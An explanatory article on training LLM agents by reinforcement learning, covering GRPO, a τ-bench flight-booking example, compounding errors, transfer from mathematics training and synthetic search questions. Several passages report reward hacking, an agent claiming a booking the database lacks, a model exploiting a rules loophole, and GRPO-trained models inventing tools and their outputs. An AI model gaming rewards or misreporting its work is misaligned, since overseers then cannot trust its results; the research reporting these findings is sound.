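# Training AI agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the limits of question-answer datasets

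## From answering questions to acting: how reinforcement learning works in each case

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Reinforcement learning's best-known early success with reasoning came from questions with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. Developers now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to search, run code or change records in a database. The two uses share most of their training methods but differ in what the model can see and change while it works.

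The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that picks the next action based on what it has seen so far. In a *rollout*, the model produces one attempt from start to finish, and the *reward* is that attempt's numerical score. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes training as alternating between two steps: the current model produces several attempts at each prompt, then an update shifts its weights towards the attempts with higher rewards. The updated model produces the next batch, so the model partly makes its own training data. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples, needs someone to supply good attempts in advance.

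### Learning from questions with checkable answers

After OpenAI's o1 drew attention to reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for training one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no prior fine-tuning. In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. For mathematics, a program gave 1 if the final answer matched a reference and 0 otherwise. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that put the reasoning and the result inside the right tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The researchers had not shown the model how to reason, but it came to write longer solutions and recheck its steps because those solutions were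 more often right.

The reasoning questions were fairly few: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. A program could mark nearly all of them with little computation. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen them lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Even for the programming problems, which were marked by running code, the tests ran only after the model had finished its answer, so it could not read the results and try again.

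DeepSeek turned these scores into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in an earlier paper, DeepSeekMath. A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the question may have been easy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. That prediction is difficult halfway through a long chain of reasoning that may still reverse itself. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts at the same question with each other. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

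$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean, 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure, average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the successful answers more probable and the failed ones less so. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. To keep the changes small, the training objective also includes a term that limits how far a single update can change the probabilities and another that penalizes drift from a reference copy of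 the model.

If all 8 attempts succeed, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about that question from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If exactly one succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as a bias of the method. The exact figures also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a later reasoning model, averages the squared distances over the whole group, as above; dividing by 7 instead of 8 would change the advantages in the earlier example to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the factors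 that determine how informative the estimate is.

GRPO's advantage over PPO seems to be mostly that it takes fewer resources. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting, but nearly as well once the researchers tuned it.

### Moving a flight booking

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, which DeepSeek listed as a limitation. A customer asking an airline's assistant to move her flight illustrates what changes once a model can act. The parts of this example come from the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. They built it to test agents, but the same parts can be used for training.

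The *task* is a goal in an environment, with a way to check whether the agent reached it. Here the database starts with an economy reservation for 20 May. The agent reaches the goal if the database ends with that reservation changed to an afternoon flight on 21 May and any difference in price charged to a particular card.

The customer's *intent* is what she wants: a flight the next day, no departure before 11 in the morning, and payment by that card. Her first message may not mention any of this. A *user simulator* plays her part. It is a language model that follows a written instruction the agent cannot read. In one transcript published by Yao and colleagues, the simulated customer wanted to book a flight from New York to Seattle and was under instruction to volunteer nothing. The agent offered two direct flights, leaving at 1 and 6 in the morning, and only then learned that she would not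 fly before 11.

The *environment* is the software the agent acts in, including the database, the tools, and the way the tools respond. One tool returns the details of a reservation, another searches for direct flights, and a third writes a new flight into the reservation. The agent never reads the database directly, only what these tools return. It also has the airline's written rules, which forbid any change of flight on a basic economy ticket and require an explicit yes from the customer before any change to the database. (Yao and colleagues call these rules the "domain policy", which is unrelated to the policy that training updates.) The writing tool does not enforce the basic economy rule, so if the agent changes a flight without looking up the reservation and the ticket turns out to be basic economy, the call still goes through and the database ends up wrong.

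*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment more broadly, as everything outside the agent, including users. Keeping the user separate is more practical, because a developer can then vary the customers without changing the airline, or the reverse.

The *harness*, also called a scaffold, sits between the model and all this. *Planarian* (2026) describes the harness as running a loop in which it calls the model with the current context, executes any tool call in the output, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses for programming. In the airline test, the harness also puts the rules in the prompt and stops the attempt after 30 actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together.

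A *turn* is one action by the agent and the observation that follows, and a *trajectory* is the whole record of an attempt. In a good trajectory here, the agent might ask for the customer's user ID and reservation number, read the reservation, and find that it can be changed because it is economy. It then asks for the new date, searches, offers what it finds, and learns about the 11 o'clock limit. It offers a later flight, asks for a means of payment, states the full change, and waits for a yes before writing the change. The number of turns a task needs is its *horizon*, which is about eight here.

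The last component is the *verifier*, the code or model that checks the attempt and sets its reward. In the airline test, it compares the final database with the goal, checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, and gives a reward of 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, a single reward given at the end. The agent's own report does not count towards the database check. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no such booking.

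Such checks can err in both directions. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn the full reward for making the right change even if it never asks the customer to confirm it. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed on a successor test after it found a loophole in the rules and served the customer better than the expected solution would have. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in some of the original tasks and rewards.

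GRPO works in this setting with little change. If the model attempts the task 8 times and 2 attempts end with the database in the correct state, the advantages are again +1.73 for those 2 and −0.58 for the other 6. Each advantage now applies to a whole trajectory, so a pointless search in a successful attempt also gets +1.73, and this problem grows with the number of turns. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the airline database, because otherwise one attempt's changes would alter what the other seven read. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to debug database code, assigns each trajectory one copy of a database, keeps that copy's changes across all calls in the attempt, and resets it before a new attempt begins.

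### The two problems side by side

The standard formal description of such problems is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the answering of a question as a degenerate case with a single step. The prompt is the only state in which the model acts, the complete answer $a$ is the only action, and the episode then ends with certainty. Training maximizes the expected reward of an answer drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights:

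$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[r(a)]$$

*Agentic reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts over several turns and earns reward for the result, is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. At turn $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$. Its action $a_t$ then helps to determine the next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

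The latest observation is rarely enough to act on, so in practice the policy works from the whole history. *CWM* (2025), an open model for research on code, chooses each action from the initial prompt and all the actions and observations so far. With one reward at the end of a trajectory $\tau$, the objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

| | Answering a question | Moving the booking |
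|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The database, the customer's hidden instruction and the conversation so far |
| What the policy sees | The whole state | Messages and tool results |
| Action | One complete answer | A message or a tool call, at every turn |
| Transition | To the end, with certainty | Tools change the database by fixed rules; the customer's replies vary |
| Reward | The answer matches the reference | The final database matches the goal |

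Zhang and colleagues write the agent's reward more generally, as a discounted sum over steps that can include credit for partial progress. Such partial credit is optional. *CWM* trains in partially observable environments with a single reward at the end of each rollout, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in customer-management software, also gives no intermediate reward.

An answer of 30,000 tokens can be treated as one step or, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes, as thousands of steps, where each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each of these steps only appends the chosen token to the text, so the current state and the token determine the next state, and all the randomness is in the policy. Length therefore does not distinguish answering questions from acting. A model that makes a mistake in its reasoning can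 correct it two lines later, using only some extra tokens. But if an agent books the wrong flight, the flight stays in the reservation until the agent notices and makes another change, which the rules may not allow.

### Three kinds of training data

Work on this subject falls into at least three categories, though writers often divide it into only two, "static data" and "interaction". Results from one category do not automatically hold for another.

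Some datasets contain questions that the model answers from memory or reasoning alone. R1's mathematics problems, for example, form a *static question-answer dataset* in the strict sense, meaning a fixed list of questions with reference answers, where the model's actions don't change what it sees next.

Other training runs keep a fixed list of questions and add a tool. ToRL, a method that Wolfe describes, used about 29,000 competition mathematics questions and a program that runs code. The model could write code mid-solution and read the output or error message, while the main reward still came from the final answer. Within 100 training steps, the share of problems on which it used code rose from 40% to 80%, and a 7-billion-parameter model ended 14.7 percentage points above a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026)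 applies the same arrangement to factual questions that need several pieces of evidence, using a search tool over a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The rollout is interactive even though the question list is static, because the model's query affects what it sees next. A bad query wastes a turn but doesn't change the encyclopedia.

In stateful tasks like the flight booking, the agent changes its environment, and the reward depends on the final state. These tasks take more work to build. *ToolSpace* (2026), a method for generating environments, needs an underlying database wherever tools create, modify or delete objects, whereas for web search it can replay stored results. It also has an intermediate class of tools that read a changeable state without altering it, such as one that lists the files in an online drive, so the distinction between a question with a tool and a stateful task is not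 entirely sharp.

Huang and colleagues claim early in their survey that static datasets are not enough to train agents, but their argument is mainly about supervised fine-tuning on examples that people wrote or curated, which they regard as bounded by human knowledge. Much of that argument does not apply to reinforcement learning on a fixed list of questions, since R1-Zero learned to reason this way without worked examples. An experiment in which agents with a search tool beat a model that answers from memory is evidence that the tool helps. Testing whether agents also need environments that they can change and damage requires a different comparison.

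## What a question-answer pair leaves out

An agent's actions decide what it sees next, and the argument for training agents inside environments starts from this fact. If the airline's agent means to search for flights on 21 May but types 12 May, it reads a different list, and every flight it then offers is on the wrong day. Training that changes an agent's policy therefore also changes the situations the agent has to handle, whereas training on a fixed list of questions always starts from the same prompts.

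An agent also has to find information it wasn't given, and a self-contained question gives it no practice at this. With the airline customer who hasn't mentioned her 11 o'clock limit, the agent has to notice what it doesn't know, choose between asking her and looking in the database, and judge when it knows enough to act. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), gives the example of WebArena, a test on working websites where the agent sees only the open tab or part of a page and must infer the rest from what it has already done.

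Mistakes also persist, like the wrongly booked flight, and each later step builds on them. Some actions are irreversible, such as a payment that has gone out or an email the customer has read.

A dataset written in advance can include only situations that its writers imagined or recorded. When an agent books the wrong flight, its own weaknesses have produced the situation it is in, and those weaknesses change during training. Interactive rollouts include such mistakes as often as the current policy makes them, and GRPO can then compare the attempts that recovered with those that did not.

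Li and colleagues borrow a term from control engineering and call training on datasets an open-loop system, in which the model responds to a fixed prompt, the training procedure compares the response with a fixed reference, and the model never receives the results of what it wrote. An environment closes the loop by returning a result for every action. They conclude that long-term stability requires a closed loop.

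This describes imitation much better than it describes reinforcement learning. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, so it was exposed to many of its own mistakes in reasoning. But it was not exposed to the consequences of mistakes in acting, such as an error message from a malformed tool call or a customer saying that this is not the flight she wanted. The survey's claim that single-turn questions teach a model to map prompts directly onto answers also fits badly with R1-Zero, whose solutions grew longer and more careful during training.

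Two other common complaints are more about fixed datasets and scoring methods than about questions. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset can be too hard for a model at first and too easy later, which is also true of a fixed list of agent tasks. Huang and colleagues object that a single recorded path gives no credit to other correct solutions. This is a fair criticism of scoring an agent by whether it repeats recorded actions, but it doesn't apply to a checker that looks only at the final answer, because that checker accepts any route to the correct answer.

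A narrower and more plausible claim is that static questions leave out the need to gather information, the feedback from a changing environment, and the consequences of acting wrongly. How much these omissions matter depends on how much a model can carry over from reasoning to acting, which only experiments can establish.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Long tasks make the omission look serious because small error rates add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that one error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. With 99% reliability and 100 steps, this is

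$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The same agent would complete the eight-turn flight booking 92% of the time. To succeed in 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. *VerlTool* (2025), a paper on a training framework for agents, reports that mathematics problems typically take one to four tool interactions, while software engineering tasks can take more than 100.

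Now suppose that the agent repairs a share $q$ of its errors before they do any lasting harm. Only the unrepaired ones count, so the chance of success becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-q)\bigr)^n$$

If the agent repairs half its errors, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises to $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. Making half as many errors would have the same effect. An agent can therefore improve on long tasks either by choosing better actions or by recovering from bad ones, and training might teach one without the other.

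Measured repair rates are somewhat below half. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 191 partial attempts that contained a failed tool call from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call software tools correctly. They gave a model one more action in each attempt to correct the error. The original model succeeded 27.2% of the time, and the same model after interactive reinforcement learning succeeded 41.4% of the time. The middle rows below show the formula's results for these rates, with reliability kept at 99% for both models.

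| Share of errors repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| 27.2% (before training) | 93% | 48% |
| 41.4% (after training) | 94% | 56% |
| Half | 95% | 61% |

The better repair rate raises the share of tasks finished by about one percentage point on 10-step tasks and about seven on 100-step tasks. With it, the trained model could make errors on 1.24% of steps, rather than 1%, and still finish as many tasks as the original.

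The independence assumption is false in several ways, which don't all change the success rate in the same direction. Tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent gets every step right on half the tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 99%, but its success rate over 100 steps is 57% rather than 37%, because the errors fall on the same tasks. Errors also cluster within an attempt, since an agent working from the wrong date is likely to get the next few steps wrong too. At a given average error rate, clustering leaves more attempts free of errors but makes it harder to recover in the attempts that do contain them. Many errors are harmless (a pointless search only wastes a turn), while an irreversible one can end the task however good the agent is at repairs. Repairs also use up turns, which matters if the harness limits the number of turns. The calculation helps explain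 why recovery is valuable on long tasks, but it is a poor way to forecast how often a particular agent will succeed.

### Better recovery, but not better steps

Zhu and colleagues investigated something close to the question of whether interactive training teaches agents to avoid errors or to repair them. They used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and compared each with its original version. Their main tests were BFCL, FrozenLake, DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL. FrozenLake is a puzzle in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises the program. In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database over several turns.

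To compare single decisions, researchers collected intermediate states, half from the original 4-billion-parameter model's attempts and half from the trained model's. From each state, they sampled 16 possible next actions from each model and averaged their quality. In FrozenLake, which is simple enough to calculate the exact value of every move, that value was the measure of quality. In DeepCoder-MT, it was the share of unit tests a program passed. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of the states in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. On average, they were no better than the original model's, and if anything slightly worse.

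The result reversed just after an error. In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program until it passed fewer tests. From these states, the trained model chose the better action 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. It also completed more of the tasks, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, these introduced errors are only stand-ins for the mistakes an agent would make itself. The BFCL repair rates, which involve errors from the models' own attempts, are consistent with these results.

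If training mostly improves recovery, its benefit should depend on whether the model has enough turns to recover. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit and told the models how many turns they had left. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after training.

| Task (full turn limit) | 4B model, quarter of limit | 4B model, full limit | 8B model, quarter of limit | 8B model, full limit |
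|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 | 34.0 → 31.9 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 | 42.8 → 31.5 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 | 29.8 → 27.0 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

Training improved performance in every case with the full turn limit. With a quarter as many turns, it didn't help the smaller model on InterCode-SQL and hurt performance in every other case. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that cannot explain the programming and database results, because each turn in those tasks is a complete submission, so a good enough agent could finish in one.

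A natural explanation is that an outcome reward doesn't penalize extra turns. An agent loses no reward for a rough first program if it can fix the program in nine more submissions, so training does little to improve first programs. Consistent with this, the reward for whole attempts on DeepCoder-MT rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Varying the turn limit during training largely prevents this decline in quality, so it seems to come from how developers usually set up training rather than from interaction itself.

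The result is worrying for actions that an agent cannot undo, such as the financial and database operations that Zhu and colleagues mention. An agent needs to be careful at every step of these tasks, because attempts to recover may come too late. A training environment that resets after each attempt can still penalize an irreversible error if the error spoils the final state. But if most errors in training are repairable, the agent practices fixing errors far more than avoiding them.

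The study is good evidence about what interactive training does to a model, but weaker evidence against static questions, because it didn't train a model on them for comparison. A model trained on single-turn programming problems might also have become better at fixing a damaged program, much as R1-Zero came to recheck its algebra. Zhu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on single-turn training. Their trained models stayed ahead of the original versions even when both had up to 128 attempts at each task, whereas earlier researchers had found that single-turn reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But the studies being compared used different tasks, and some other studies report that longer single-turn training does help a model find solutions it couldn't find before.

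### Imitation and static questions are different baselines

A second experiment, in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), at first appears to provide the missing comparison. It tested models on nine customer-service domains from τ-bench and its two successors. Qwen3-14B solved an average of 26.6% of tasks as released, 25.4% after supervised fine-tuning on recorded dialogues, and 42.5% after interactive GRPO (the mean of three training runs). For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 22.2%, 22.7% and 34.7%. The Qwen3-14B results could be read as showing no benefit from static data and a 17-point gain from interaction.

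The recorded data, however, were 1,580 multi-turn conversations with tool calls rather than question-answer pairs. The model learned to imitate the assistant's side of these conversations. The GRPO models started from that fine-tuned version and practised on airline and retail tasks with a simulated customer for 120 training steps of 128 conversations each, 15,360 in total. So the final stage added learning from reward, practice on the model's own attempts, a lot of extra computation, and tasks from two of the test domains. Together these changes helped considerably, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, and none of its arms used reinforcement learning on static questions.

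In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the agent advises a customer who has to change settings on her own phone. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% there before fine-tuning, 1.8% after it and 26.3% after GRPO, although the reinforcement learning data contained no telecom tasks. The data contained no banking tasks either, and in that domain the model scored 3.1%, 4.1% and 3.8% at the same three stages. On the original τ-bench retail tasks, fine-tuning lowered its score from 59.1% to 49.6% and GRPO raised it only to 58.3%, so part of GRPO's effect there was to undo damage from fine-tuning.

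Reinforcement learning can use a fixed list of questions without imitating recorded answers, as R1-Zero's training did. Writers on this subject often treat imitation and static data as the same thing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, defines static training as learning from fixed trajectories, either by imitating them or by learning which of two recorded responses is preferable. It lists as drawbacks that the model does not explore and cannot surpass the human demonstrator, but neither applies to reinforcement learning on fixed questions.

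*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) compared training methods for Qwen2.5 7B on MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks on web pages. With the same computation, runs that switched early from imitating a larger model to reinforcement learning did better than runs that only imitated it. They were also the only runs to improve by more than 30% on both unseen goals and unseen tasks. This is a good reason to move on from demonstrations early. But the baseline was imitation, so even with computation matched, the comparison doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning had to take place on web pages.

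### What mathematics training carries over

A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on static questions and the other on stateful tasks, using the same method and amount of computation. It would then test both on stateful tasks that neither had seen, preferably after teaching both the required tool-call format. Such experiments are scarce, and the published comparisons each lack some part of this design, but they show that training on questions can help agents.

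The closest study is by Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning. One practised only on mathematics questions, and the other two practised on the same questions plus the games Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. In the games, one of these two received an ordinary outcome reward, while the other received a reward for each move, calculated by a program that could solve the game. All three versions had 100 updates, each using eight answers to each of 64 mathematics questions. The researchers then tested them, without further training, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

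| Training | ALFWorld, success | WebShop, partial-credit score | WebShop, full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, outcome reward | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

Training on mathematics questions alone raised success in ALFWorld about ninefold, although the questions involved no rooms, objects or actions. Adding games with an outcome reward did not measurably improve ALFWorld success further, since the difference between 11.6% and 11.0% is well within the spread between evaluation runs, but it raised the partial-credit score in WebShop by 11 points. The best results came from adding games and rewarding each move, which suggests that both the interaction and the kind of reward mattered.

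The comparison favours the versions with games, because they had extra computation on top of the same mathematics. But the games have no customers or software tools, so they are a weak stand-in for the interactive practice that developers of agents would choose. Part of the benefit from mathematics may just be that the model learned to give usable answers. The untrained model scored 7% on a set of four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to produce a valid answer. Mathematics training helped a weak model get further into the WebShop task, but full success stayed around 1% for every version.

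Training seems to carry over less to precise tool use. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions with a Python tool. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.1% to 60.9% without any science training, but its performance on the tool-use benchmark BFCL stayed at about the level of the fine-tuned model it started from. Practice with one tool, on problems the model could mostly solve by reasoning, did not visibly improve its ability to call other tools.

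*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a model that was also trained only on mathematics with a tool. The model averaged 53.2% on three broader reasoning tests, compared with 44.7% for the original 7-billion-parameter model without tools. The "domains" are subjects such as science and theorem-based problems, and all three tests consist of questions with reference answers. The model learned to use its tool for new kinds of questions, but these tests don't measure whether it can act in an environment that its actions change.

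The Russian company Yandex reached a blunter conclusion from an earlier stage of training a larger model. Its report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has a section headed "Reasoning Alone Is Insufficient for Agents". Yandex trained a version of the model on difficult reasoning problems without tool-use data, then gave it the same introductory fine-tuning on agent tasks as a Qwen base model. It did substantially worse than the Qwen model on most agent tests. Adding tool-use trajectories to the pretraining data closed much of the gap. In a separate comparison, Yandex applied reinforcement learning to models pretrained with and without agent data. The one with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level of performance.

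This result is relevant to what a model needs before reinforcement learning can work well. But in its reasoning stage the model learned to predict existing worked solutions, so the result is not a failure of reinforcement learning on questions. The Qwen model also differs from Yandex's in much more than its tool-use data. In the same report, a final stage that mixed reasoning with agent data raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs, from 31.0% to 54.2%, and on τ²-bench from 69.1% to 73.8%. Because the stage included both, it is unclear which kind of data caused the gains.

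Training on questions can also make an agent more likely to make things up when it lacks a tool it needs. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models for information they could get only with a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, but withheld the tool. The right response is to admit that the tool is missing. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by GRPO on school mathematics problems, it became steadily more likely to invent a tool and its output instead. This fits the worry about self-contained questions, since training only on solvable problems doesn't teach a model when to stop.

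Yet reinforcement learning on tool tasks also raised the model's rate of invention, from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tool available and from 54.7% to 100% with only an irrelevant tool available. The same training improved its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL from 13.6% to 23.5%. When Yin and colleagues repeated the training without requiring the model to reason before acting, invention with no tool available rose only to 41.4%. They conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the problem. Interactive tasks don't teach a model to recognize a missing tool unless some of them lack a needed tool and reward the model for saying so.

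Success in one environment does not reliably carry over to another either. Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Success on unseen airline tasks rose from 26.1% to 34.8%, and on unseen retail tasks from 41.5% to 43.4%. In telecom, which was not in the training, success fell from 20.2% to 13.5%, and the share of tasks that the model solved in all three trials fell from 7.0% to zero. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on airline and retail tasks and saw telecom success in τ²-bench rise from 2.6% to 30.7%. Their model had first imitated recorded tool-use conversations from a wider range of tasks, and it had more room to improve because its initial telecom score was much lower. The two groups also used different training tasks and evaluation settings, and neither experiment shows which of these differences explains the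 opposite results in telecom.

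## Search agents: the case where question-answer pairs still work

Web search is the clearest case of developers training capable agents on little more than questions and short answers. As in R1's mathematics training, the questions are fixed and the reward is based on a reference answer, but the model has to find the answer on pages it hasn't seen. The results depend a good deal on how hard the answers are to find by searching.

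Search-R1 (2025) is an early and widely copied recipe for training search agents. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Search-R1's training data as a mix of two existing datasets: Natural Questions, which collects questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model writes queries, reads what a search tool returns from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and earns its reward by a simple rule based on the final answer. Training seems to have helped mainly on questions that needed more than one search. In the paper's comparison of 3-billion-parameter models, an untrained model that searched once per question got 42.6% of single-fact questions right, and Search-R1 got 45.1%. On questions that combine several facts, the figures were 15.2% and 24.9%.

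Even the combined questions take few steps to answer. To find the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, an agent searches for the film, reads the name Steven Spielberg, searches for him and reads Cincinnati. The first result supplies the second query, so there is little to plan. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) puts the typical length of such questions at one or two rounds.

OpenAI's BrowseComp, an April 2025 test of 1,266 questions, leaves no such trail. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once had help from selfless ascetics, has a reputation for humour, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. Each clue fits many characters and none makes a good query, so the agent has to propose candidates, test them against the clues and drop most of them. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues,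 2025) notes that human annotators failed on more than half of the questions despite two hours of effort. Early open agents did far worse. In *WebSailor*'s comparison, R1-Searcher-7B scored 0.4% and WebDancer-32B 2.5%.

### Writing a question backwards from its answer

People take a long time to write such questions by hand. A program can write them faster by starting from known facts, choosing some as clues to an answer, and then making the clues vaguer. This makes the answer hard to find, but a response is still easy to check because the program already has the correct answer.

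*WebSailor* starts from a rare entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It searches the web for the entity's features and for related entities, and builds a graph with the entities as nodes and their relationships as edges. It then continues either from a new entity or from an earlier one, chosen at random, until the graph has a set number of edges. If it always moved on to a new entity, the graph would be a chain, which produces questions like the one about *Jaws*. Growing a graph outwards from a starting entity tends to produce a tree, so *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also adds links that close loops.

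The next step is to pick a small connected piece of the graph for each question. Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, follow a path of five to nine steps through an existing graph. They visit only entities with four to eight outgoing links, since heavily linked ones are easy to guess and sparsely linked ones make the path hard to extend. Huawei Cloud's post-training team (2026), in *SearchArt*, instead samples many pieces and ranks them by how connected, deep and wide they are, and by how widely their evidence is spread over different sources. (Its published formula for spread, the standard deviation of facts per source divided by the mean, is oddly highest when one source supplies most of the facts.)

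A language model then writes the question and hides names, dates and numbers. Liu and colleagues, who let a model browse from a Wikipedia topic instead of building an explicit graph, published one question before and after this step. The first version described a World Cup match with a record attendance. Exactly 26 years later, the match's referee was chairman of a club that beat Manchester United in an FA Cup final. The attendance record identifies a match in 1950, and adding 26 years gives the 1976 final. The answer is the 83rd minute, when the winning goal was scored. The rewritten version drops the attendance record and the 26 years. It calls Manchester United a "First Division giant" and the scorer's home city, Portsmouth, a "centuries-old Royal Naval stronghold". The answer is the same, but there is no longer an obvious place to start searching.

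Too much blurring lets several answers fit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, a newer test, control for this with a graph of 7.6 million Wikipedia entities. In one of their two designs, three relations point to the answer, and each relation $i$ has a set $S_i$ of entities that would satisfy it. Each set must have more than three members, and the sets must also meet two conditions:

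$$|S_i \cap S_j| > 1 \text{ for every pair}, \qquad |S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3| = 1$$

An agent therefore needs all three clues to identify the single answer, because any two leave several candidates. This guarantee covers only the links in the graph. Human reviewers confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the finished questions. For the rest, they found no second answer but couldn't rule one out.

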